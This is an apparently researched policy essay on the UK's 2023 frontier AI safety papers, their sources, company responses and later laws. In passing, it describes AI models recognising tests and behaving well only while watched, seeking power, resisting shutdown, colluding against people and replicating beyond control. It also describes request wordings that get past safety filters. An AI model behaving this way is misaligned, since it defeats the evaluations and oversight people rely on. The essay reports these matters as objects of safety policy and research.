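In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. DSIT took six of its nine processes from these. It combined the commitments on sharing information and left out one to use AI on society's greatest problems. It suggested two processes of its own. It listed responsible capability scaling first without giving a source, although it said the order did not reflect importance.

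| Process | What a company would do | Origin | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause | None given | 7 |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models for dangers, partly by having people attack them | July commitments | 4 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments, users and the public about models and their risks | July commitments | 3 |
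| Security controls | Protect models and data from theft and tampering | July commitments | 8 |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Let outsiders report faults | July commitments | 3 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Research watermarks and similar labels | July commitments | 3 |
| Research on risks | Study the dangers and publish the results | July commitments | 4 |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Filter requests and restrict suspicious users | DSIT's addition | 6 |
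| Data input controls and audits | Check training data for dangerous or biased material | DSIT's addition | 4 |

Much of this is ordinary good practice. The long section on security refers companies to guidance from British security agencies on supply chains, staff vetting and insider threats, most of which would apply equally to a bank. The main difference from ordinary security advice is the emphasis on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

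### Responsible capability scaling, step by step

DSIT divided responsible capability scaling into seven practices:

1. Assess the risks before developing a model, before releasing it and while people are using it. The assessment should cover severe harms even if they are unlikely.
2. Set risk thresholds, which are findings that would trigger action. They should be specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has reached one.
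3. Commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, assess the remaining risk, because they may not be enough.
4. Match the safeguards to the stage of development. Some models may be dangerous even to possess, because thieves could take the weights, while others are dangerous only after a wide release.
5. Prepare to pause training or withdraw a model if it reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards. Customers should know beforehand that they could lose access.
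6. Share the methods of assessment and the safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Make named people responsible for important decisions, and let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy.

Suppose a company does not want to sell a model that lets beginners break into office computer networks. It asks 100 volunteers with no security training to spend a day attacking a copy of a small firm's network. Two succeed using only a search engine. The company sets its threshold at 20 successes with the model's help and adds an early-warning level at 10. It promises to tighten security around the model's weights at the warning level and to add filters that block requests for hacking help at the threshold. In that case, it will release the model only if no more than five volunteers succeed despite the filters.

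Halfway through training, 12 volunteers succeed, so the company secures the weights before continuing. With the finished model, 26 succeed. The company informs the government and adds the filters, and in a new test only 4 succeed. An outside team then finds a way of wording requests that gets past the filters, and 15 volunteers succeed with it. The remaining risk is above the company's limit, so it postpones the release and resumes work on the filters.

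The warning level makes the company less likely to miss its threshold by chance. If a model would enable exactly 20% of all beginners to succeed, fewer than 20 out of 100 volunteers would succeed in about 46% of tests, so a company relying on the threshold alone would often miss it. Fewer than 10 would succeed in only about 0.2% of tests. DSIT similarly recommended "deliberately conservative thresholds" because a model can pass a dangerous level before its developer has the safeguards ready.

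No calculation shows that 20 is the right threshold. If the company had chosen 30, it could have sold the same model without filters and still kept all its promises.

DSIT accepted that developers could not yet write tests for every danger. It advised them to use expert forecasts and unexpected observations as well as tests, to consult governments and other outsiders when setting thresholds, and to revise those thresholds over time.

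### The origin of the scaling idea

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out on 26 September, when the group was still called ARC Evals. It describes five parts of a good policy, all of which have a close counterpart in DSIT's list:

| METR, September 2023 | DSIT, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Limits: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue | Risk thresholds |
| Protections: what the company needs to contain the risks | Safeguards agreed for each threshold |
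| Evaluation: how to notice warning signs promptly | Risk assessments and continual monitoring |
| Response: a pause if protections cannot improve quickly | Preparations to pause |
| Accountability: ways to verify that the company follows the policy | Named responsibility and outside verification |

A week earlier, Anthropic (2023) had adopted the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became more capable than its safety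 measures could handle.

In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), Christiano was by then one of seven outside advisers to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. DSIT also thanked his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, for contributing to the processes paper. The scaling section therefore very likely came from this group, although no footnote confirms it.

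The UK government also influenced work on responsible scaling, promoting the idea while its inventors were still developing it. Anthropic wrote that its commitments were partly in the spirit of policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US, and METR's page lists a speech by the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, among other discussions of responsible scaling.

METR also explained why people who disagree about existential risk could all support such a policy. A company promises to continue its work until dangerous capabilities appear and then stop, which offers something both to people who think it is too early to worry and to people who expect disaster. This suited a government that had not taken a side, because DSIT could recommend preparing for a pause without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

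DSIT's version was milder in both the risks it named and the commitment it asked for. METR had written that a policy might require an indefinite pause if an AI system had the potential to cause human extinction, and Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. DSIT's examples of unacceptable risks were cyberattacks and fraud. Anthropic also committed to pausing, while DSIT asked companies to "make preparations" to pause.

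DSIT's processes paper also gives no advice to a company that would fall behind careless rivals if it stopped work for safety reasons. METR feared this outcome, and suggested that a company might continue past its own limits if its rivals posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR was candid about competitive pressure, but almost any company could use this exception by persuading itself that its rivals were the greater danger.

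### Tests for extreme risks

DSIT's section on model evaluations resembles *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), which proposed tests for dangers that could kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or seriously disrupt society. Toby Shevlane and several of the other 20 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The rest included Christiano, Yoshua Bengio, two GovAI researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the University of Cambridge.

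"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to do so. It recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. Under this rule, a model that could take over a power company's computers needs strong safeguards even if it has always behaved well.

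Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test smaller models before training a large one, to repeat the tests during training, and to test again before and after release. They said a company should delay or pause training if the results were worrying, and should also give outside researchers and auditors access. DSIT recommended tests at the same four stages and gave more detail about outside access. It said outsiders should have enough time, be able to train the model further, and see versions without the safeguards, since users or thieves might remove them.

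Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities. DSIT's examples cover five of them: cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, help with weapons, and spreading to other computers. DSIT left out political strategy, long-term planning, building other AI systems, and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell when people are testing it. DSIT said its list was not complete, but the four missing capabilities are among those that matter most for gaining and keeping power.

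DSIT also left out several warnings about the tests. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that developers might train models to pass, much as Volkswagen had designed cars to do well in emissions tests. A model that recognised a test might behave well only until it was over. And a company that learned that a competitor's model had dangerous new capabilities might conclude that it was falling behind and cut back on safety, behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled at Oxford. DSIT acknowledged only that nobody knew how reliable the existing tests were. It recommended that AI companies share information with each other, and it raised the risk to commercial secrets but not the risk of speeding up a race.

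### Controllability and autonomous replication

DSIT asked companies to test for "controllability issues", which it defined as tendencies of models to use their capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. It noted in a footnote that controllability is "also sometimes referred to as 'alignment' or 'steerability'". DSIT's definition is close to Shevlane and colleagues' description of alignment, which concerns a model's "propensity" to apply its capabilities harmfully. It is also clearer than GO-Science's definition of misalignment in Annex A, because it concerns what a model tends to do.

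Shevlane and colleagues listed behaviours that alignment tests should look for, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems against people. They cited Carlsmith on the disempowerment of humanity, and the two 2016 papers on off switches that GO-Science used. DSIT named none of these behaviours. In its section on research, it listed offensive or biased answers among the things that better controllability would prevent. The word "catastrophic" appears once in the processes paper, in a list of subjects on which evaluators may need expertise, and "existential" does not appear.

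This wording has practical advantages. An engineer can test whether a model follows instructions without forming a view on human extinction, and a company is more likely to publish the results of a controllability test than those of a test for AI takeover. But it puts very different failures in one category. A chatbot that insults a customer and a model that escapes to another computer both have a controllability issue, and DSIT did not indicate how much more the second should worry a company.

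DSIT's example of a controllability issue was "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning capabilities that could let a model copy itself to other computers and run there. ARC Evals used the same phrase, whereas the White House commitments referred to "self-replication" and Shevlane and colleagues to "self-proliferation". This is good evidence that DSIT took the idea from ARC Evals. ARC Evals' definition also included acquiring resources and adapting to new challenges, which DSIT's short explanation leaves out.

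DSIT put replication in the wrong category, because the ability to replicate is a capability, and a model may have it without any tendency to use it. ARC Evals worried about criminals and hostile states deploying such models, as well as about models escaping on their own. A company that followed DSIT's list could find that its model cannot replicate and wrongly conclude that the model is well aligned.

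### GovAI's survey of experts

GovAI had also surveyed experts on which safety practices AI companies should adopt. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The survey team invited 92 people in April and May 2023 and received 51 replies. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with each statement, and a majority supported every practice but one.

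| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.9 |
| Notify other AI companies before release | 0.4 |

For the most popular practices, 98% agreement means that all but one of the 51 respondents agreed. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the researchers chose people they considered leading experts in AI safety and governance, and about half worked at AI companies. The statements were also general enough that respondents could agree a company should pause if a model is "sufficiently" dangerous without agreeing on how dangerous that is. Schuett and colleagues recognised both problems and thought the vague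 wording had probably increased agreement.

DSIT's menu includes many of the same practices, such as identity checks on customers, gradual release and rewards for people who report faults. These proposals were already common, so the overlap is weak evidence that DSIT took them from the survey. DSIT also included practices that respondents supported only weakly. It wanted companies to give governments details of a model before training and again at release, although respondents from AI companies rated notifying a government before release at only 0.5. It did not ask companies to appoint a chief risk officer (1.4) or to avoid hype (1.2). This suggests that officials followed their own priorities, especially getting information for the government, and not just the survey results.

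They very probably knew about the survey. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes sharing the results widely with policymakers in the UK and the EU. GovAI also wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to DSIT.

The processes paper has only seven notes, and one of them just points to another section. For most of its ideas, readers have to judge the evidence of borrowing from the texts and from what is known about the people involved:

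| Idea in the processes paper | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some training data may make models more dangerous | Anderljung and colleagues | Documented: DSIT cites them |
| Standard documentation for training data | Timnit Gebru and colleagues; Emily Bender and Batya Friedman | Documented: DSIT cites them |
| Thresholds, safeguards and a pause | METR, Anthropic | Strong: same structure, close dates, shared advisers |
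| Autonomous replication and adaptation | METR | Strong: same phrase |
| Controllability as a tendency | Shevlane and colleagues | Moderate: similar definition |
| Tests before, during and after training | Shevlane and colleagues | Moderate: same sequence |
| Identity checks, gradual release | Schuett and colleagues | Weak: many others proposed them |

Bender, whom DSIT cited in the discussion paper only as a sceptic, appears here for her earlier work on documenting data.

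### How the companies answered

In September, Donelan had asked leading companies to publish their policies in each of the nine areas. The government named six companies on 27 October. Inflection also published its policy, and UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it with the others, so all seven companies that had made the White House commitments took part.

In *Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?* (2023), researchers led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, including Lannquist, quickly compared the first six responses with the government's list of 42 practices. They gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one if it might meet the practice and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. Fifteen people took part in the scoring, and at least two checked every score independently.

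| Company | Score | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | The only published scaling policy | Discussed users' data instead of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Researchers must apply to a special team to use new data | Scaling policy unfinished |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Scaling policy unfinished |
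| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | No commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Research on risks | Security of model weights and prevention of misuse |

The government had said in its announcement that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action, but only Anthropic had published a policy that the reviewers could score.

No company met the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency, or the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. None did particularly well at sharing information with governments, which fits the lukewarm answers company staff had given in GovAI's survey. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, though the reviewers suspected DSIT had worded that practice too vaguely.

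The scores are a useful guide to what companies promised, but not to how safe they were, because the reviewers read policies and did not inspect what companies did. The reviewers also gave every practice the same weight. Responsible capability scaling accounts for 14 of the 84 points, so a company with no scaling policy could have scored 83% by meeting everything else, which is more than Anthropic got. Meta scored low partly because it releases model weights openly, and DSIT wrote its advice on misuse for companies that keep control of their models.

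The reviewers also treated the list as a standard of "best practice", which the government had avoided doing. Its announcement said that best practices did not yet exist for frontier AI. But the comparison shows how a voluntary list can be useful, since within days outsiders could say which companies had promised less than others, and in which areas.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, used a much stricter standard. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judged that most of the government's requests were fine but that none of the companies' policies was "close to adequate". It also said that independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing" from the requests. DSIT recommended outside evaluations and audits but left the overall assessment of risk to the company.

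### Companies that set their own limits

In the invented example, the company chose the test, the threshold and the safeguards, and could revise them all later. DSIT wrote that companies would be "best placed" to decide which of the practices it described applied to them. But it recognised that risk thresholds often concern externalities, and a company that would bear only part of the damage from a cyberattack has a reason to set its threshold too high.

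*What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a page on the forum LessWrong, records other objections. Critics say that these policies take pressure off governments to regulate, and that they require worried outsiders to prove a model is dangerous instead of requiring its developer to prove it is safe. They also call the policies promissory notes, because companies can leave the hardest parts for later. Anthropic's policy was open to this complaint because it defined the safeguards for level 3 but left level 4 undefined, promising to define it before training a level 3 model. Anthropic compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it".

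METR replied that companies could adopt voluntary policies quickly, while effective test-based rules would take a lot of work and repeated revision. Regulators could then start from practices that companies had already tried and hire the people who had carried them out. After readers objected, METR revised its page on 26 October to make clearer that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation. According to LessWrong, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic went further and called the policies "pauses done right".

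This is a good argument for starting with voluntary policies, but it depends on governments following them up. After the summit, Donelan defended the list as a way to encourage a "race to the top", a phrase Dario Amodei also uses. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she called responsible capability scaling "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers". The comparison supports the critics more than her, because English law requires landlords to fit smoke alarms. That December, she ruled out an AI bill in that session of Parliament, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) on AI.

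In a nine-country survey that the government published with the processes paper, most respondents in every country thought independent experts should test powerful AI. Support ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. At the summit, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and those present promised to work with the UK's new AI Safety Institute on tests before release.

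### From Seoul to American state law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This second promise is stronger than DSIT's request to prepare for a pause, although each company still chose its own thresholds.

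According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies later signed, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. The 12 included Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which had a published scaling policy when the Cambridge-led group reviewed them. The other eight had not published a framework, although the original deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025.

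The UK AI Security Institute updated the advice in 2025 with *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which groups the practices under identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. The 2023 processes paper covered a wider range of topics, including watermarks and biased data. The institute's paper concentrates on severe risks, and so on the part of the 2023 advice that came from METR and Anthropic.

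The first binding rules came from outside the UK. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, protect model weights and use outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, which describes loss of control more directly than anything in the processes paper.

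New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

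| Practice from the 2023 menu | Legal position in these states |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compulsory in California; from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days in California; within 72 hours in New York |
| Independent audits | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Set risk thresholds | Compulsory in California, but the developer chooses the level |
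| Pause at a threshold | California enforces a pause only if the developer's own framework promises one |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the minimum at which the strictest rules apply, and far less for the largest companies. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can't be fined for breaking a promise to pause if it never made one.

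Competition can weaken the promises too. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes concerns about approaches that let companies relax their safeguards when a competitor releases a model. GovAI researchers have also studied how outsiders could check whether companies follow their frameworks. Such checks would make the promises more reliable but not stricter. In the invented example, an auditor who checked only compliance would pass the company whether it had set its threshold at 20 or 30.

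## Who was cited, who advised and who objected

Researchers who study existential risk supplied some of the most contested claims in the papers. They wrote only a small share of the works cited in the notes but made up a larger share of the people who advised on the drafts. In the autumn of 2023, campaigners and journalists argued that a small network funded by the same few donors had set the government's agenda.

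### Counting the sources

The count below follows three rules:

- Each work counts once per paper, however many notes mention it.
- Notes that only define a term or explain a calculation do not count.
- A work belongs to whoever employed its author when it came out. If a work has several authors, the first one named in the note decides.

| Source | Discussion paper | Annex A | Processes paper |
|---|---|---|---|
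| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cambridge's two centres | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy and Epoch | 13 | at least 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | about 65 | about 23 | 0 |
| Other university researchers | about 120 | about 80 | 1 |
| News outlets, public bodies, businesses and others | about 100 | about 75 | 4 |
| Total | about 310 | 183 | 6 |

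The notes seldom give an author's employer, so the larger figures could be wrong by several works in either direction.

By this count, the specialist groups in the first four rows wrote about 8% of the works cited in the UK government's discussion paper, and the three AI companies wrote about 21%. Other university researchers wrote more than the specialist groups and the companies combined.

DSIT cited each group's work in different parts of the paper. Twelve of the 13 works from Open Philanthropy and Epoch are about what AI could do or how fast it was improving, and the other is Carlsmith's report on power-seeking. About half of the companies' works are cited in the same sections, and many are product announcements or technical reports on the models. Four of GovAI's seven works are by the economist Anton Korinek. Two of these are about how economists can use chatbots, one is about market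 concentration, and one is about differences in people's values. GovAI's other three works are about access to models, phishing, and cooperation between AI systems. DSIT cited none of GovAI's work in its section on loss of control.

The Future of Humanity Institute's four works support passages on a wider range of topics: automated AI research, expert surveys, the race between developers, and loss of control. DSIT cited the one Cambridge work, on threats to informed decision-making in democracies, in its discussion of misinformation.

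### Why the totals mislead

Counting citations gives every source equal weight. In note 126, DSIT cited six works to show that mathematical proofs can establish some limited facts about how AI systems behave. In note 269, it cited one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to show that reducing human control would advance many unintended goals. DSIT could have left out the first claim with little effect on the paper, but the argument about AI systems taking control depends on the second.

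The total counts each work only once, so it also doesn't show how often DSIT relied on each one. ARC Evals' study of AI agents, for example, counts once, although DSIT used it in four notes.

The rule about employers also produces odd results. Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* while he worked at OpenAI, so it counts as a company source. Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance counts as a Google DeepMind source, because he had left GovAI by the time it appeared. Jonas Sandbrink's paper on biological misuse counts as ordinary university research, although Open Philanthropy funded him. Adding these works and those of smaller safety organisations would raise the specialists' share of the discussion paper from 8% to about 11%.

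The problem is worse in Annex A. GO-Science's three sources for its pathways to catastrophe all came from outside the groups in the table's first four rows, so the table suggests that GO-Science hardly used existential-risk research in the one document that discusses existential risk by name.

Sceptics make up an even smaller share. The discussion paper cites only about three works arguing that human-level AI is far off or that loss of control is unlikely, and Annex A cites about five. Both papers cite research by Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath and colleagues, who found that language models' apparently sudden new skills mostly come from following examples in the prompt. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, comments collected on the day the government announced the papers, Tayyar Madabushi said that his research removed a main reason for fearing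 an existential threat. DSIT's note cites the research only as evidence that models rely on crude shortcuts and doesn't mention its bearing on existential risk.

Annex A does cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which DSIT left out of the discussion paper.

### The discussion paper's reviewers

DSIT thanked eight reviewers:

| Reviewer | Field or employer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist, Université de Montréal |
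| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center |
| Arvind Narayanan | Computer scientist, Princeton |
| Sara Hooker | Cohere, an AI company |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face, an AI company |
| William Isaac | Google DeepMind, ethics |
| Alexander Babuta | Alan Turing Institute, security |
| John McDermid | University of York, safety engineering |

Only Bengio and Christiano, among the panel's members, were prominent for warning that AI might escape human control. Narayanan was well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Hooker, Solaiman and Isaac had worked on bias and other social effects. The panel DSIT chose was therefore unlikely to favour concerns about existential risk.

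Seven of the eight reviewers, all except Babuta, had written or co-written works cited in the notes. This is normal when a government asks leading researchers to review a summary of their own field, but it gives them little reason to ask whether the paper relies too much on people like them. Bengio and Christiano commented on a section that cites them both to support its argument. No reviewer had a similar stake in the one sceptical article it cites, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna.

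DSIT wrote that the panel "only provided comments for consideration". It did not publish the comments with the paper, so outsiders cannot tell what panel members such as Narayanan and Christiano said, or whether DSIT acted on their advice.

### The contributors to the other papers

GO-Science named 50 people in Annex A, as well as institutions such as the Royal Society. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield came from Cambridge's existential-risk centres, Korinek from GovAI, and Connor Leahy and Charlotte Stix from newer organisations concerned with AI safety. Nobody came from the Future of Humanity Institute. The University of Edinburgh supplied five people, as many as the Cambridge centres, GovAI and the newer organisations combined.

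The companies had a much larger presence. Seven contributors worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic and OpenAI had one each. IBM, Microsoft, Stability AI and Cohere also took part. GO-Science's warning about commercial interests applied to what industry figures said in private, which would include these consultations.

The list also includes several critics. Jack Stilgoe had complained that the government let industry set the agenda. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, studies the ethics of technology, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, has often played down fears of an AI takeover. GO-Science noted that contributors did not necessarily agree with the result and thanked them for working to "unreasonable deadlines". Hurried consultation usually favours people who already have a view ready,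 which may have helped the companies and the specialist groups.

Specialists in catastrophic risk were most prominent in the UK government's processes paper, in which DSIT thanked nine organisations and four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Four of the organisations work largely on catastrophic risks: the Alignment Research Center, GovAI, the Centre for Long Term Resilience, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had called for a pause in AI development in March 2023. The others included the British Computer Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society. The British Computer Society's chief executive told the Science Media Centre that more than 1,300 people had signed its letter calling AI a force for good and not an existential threat.

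The processes paper has the fewest citations and the largest share of specialist advisers, and readers can see almost none of those advisers' influence in its footnotes. DSIT also showed the paper to the companies whose policies it was meant to help readers judge.

### Who wrote the papers

None of the papers names its authors. DSIT was responsible for the discussion paper and the processes paper, and GO-Science for Annex A, but it is not publicly known which officials wrote which passages, what the first drafts looked like or who had the final say on disputed sentences.

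Several people moved between the specialist groups and the government at about this time. GovAI lent staff to DSIT, though the papers don't show whether those staff helped write them. In September 2023, the government's *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project would join the Taskforce on secondment to help develop tests of AI's social effects. It also announced that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his team would work with the Taskforce before the summit to involve more scientists. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

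Jade Leung had helped found GovAI and later worked at OpenAI. According to the AI Safety Institute, she joined in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer. The discussion paper came out that month, so she had little time to influence it.

These moves show that the groups had access to the government, but not that anyone from the Taskforce drafted the papers. Taskforce staff were mostly hired to test models, and a secondment to design social tests is not evidence of who wrote a paragraph on misalignment. Settling the question would require the drafts and the comments on them.

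The companies could also speak to the government directly, in conversations that footnotes would not record. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025), published in *Time*, recounts that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street in May 2023 to discuss AI.

### The case that a network set the agenda

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced the letter, which the group had organised with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories said the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. UNI Global Union, which signed the letter, published a passage describing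 the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote ‘existential risks’ of ‘frontier’ AI systems". The signatories also called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*.

The letter was about the summit and its guest list and did not name a network of donors. Others made that accusation. Politico had published a story in September about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Sunak's plans. On the day of the open letter, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, which argued that conflicts of interest and effective altruism threatened the Taskforce's independence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its largest donors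 prioritise existential risk.

The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) set out the links in detail:

- Christiano, who advised the Taskforce, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He worked at OpenAI at the time and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center.
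- David Krueger, a researcher on the Taskforce, had received five grants from donors linked to effective altruism, worth $2.34 million in total. He had also helped to arrange a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.
- Mila had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016.
- Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included Hassabis.

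Christiano reviewed the discussion paper, and DSIT relied on Karnofsky, two of his colleagues and Epoch for much of what it wrote about the pace of progress. Open Philanthropy employed or helped to fund all of them, though readers could easily take them for independent sources. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources would be, although shared funding does not make any of them wrong and Epoch's measurements can be checked.

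The Citizens' case has weaknesses. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million, but research grants normally pay for students, equipment and salaries, and neither account covers how he used the money. The Citizens also treated links to Google and links to effective altruism as evidence of one combined influence. The two interests can conflict, because a company wants to sell its models, while many researchers funded by these donors want governments to restrict them. The Citizens argued that large companies benefit if talk of a distant apocalypse draws attention away from present harms, and if heavy rules keep out smaller rivals. This is possible, but their report describes only motives and connections and gives no example of the Taskforce changing a decision because of them.

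DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Academics have described the network more carefully. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruists, longtermists and existential-risk researchers had formed a community that produces its own knowledge and recruits its own members. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. The government's notes cite many such sources. DSIT cited two forum essays on gradual loss of control, and GO-Science cited three posts on the AI Alignment Forum and one on LessWrong. Forum posts can be good, and Christiano's drew serious criticism in the comments, but the critics there mostly shared his assumptions, while people like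 Bender were arguing elsewhere.

### Replies from the government's side

The papers themselves are the best evidence that existential risk did not crowd out everything else. Several academics who had expected a paper about existential risk were pleasantly surprised. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre that he was relieved to see more attention to known, near-term risks, though he called the neglect of AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton thought the government's thinking was moving away from existential risk. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, whom GO-Science had consulted, said the reports summarised the research well. She wanted more experts in language technology and social science, and warned against leaving decisions to big technology companies.

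Even if the paper was balanced, the summit might not have been, so these comments do not rebut the open letter. Gina Neff of Cambridge complained that most people's concerns were "not on the table", and Mike Cook of King's College London saw the influence of private companies in the government's message.

DSIT worded its report cautiously, attributing the more alarming views to "some experts" and calling catastrophic loss of control hypothetical. Readers could still miss this caution. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the Oxford race model whose work DSIT had cited, told the Science Media Centre that the report made "the bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. DSIT had not itself claimed that AI might destroy humanity. Armstrong was by then running Aligned AI, a start-up working on unintended goals, and he went on to describe its progress. This was a conflict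 of interest that a search for donors would not reveal.

The government's practical defence is that it had few people to ask. Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report that DSIT had one AI researcher when he arrived to lead the Taskforce in June 2023. Hogarth (2023) reported on 30 October that the Taskforce had tripled its research team's capacity since its first progress report in September and had 11 partner organisations. Before the summit, hardly anyone outside the companies had tested whether a frontier model could copy itself, so the government had to ask ARC Evals if it wanted to know.

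The scarcity of experts explains less about the rest of the agenda. Britain had many experts on employment, discrimination and data protection, and DSIT cited some of them. Mittelstadt objected to Sunak's claim that nobody understood AI well enough to regulate it, saying that researchers had spent years studying its social effects. The government held wider discussions before the summit, but its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* describes them as building on the discussion paper and informing future work, rather than shaping the paper itself.

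Outside commentators were also divided. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, defended Sunak's attempt to lead but noted criticism of the summit's narrow guest list. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* judged that the summit had contributed substantively to international AI governance, even though it emphasised long-term risks.

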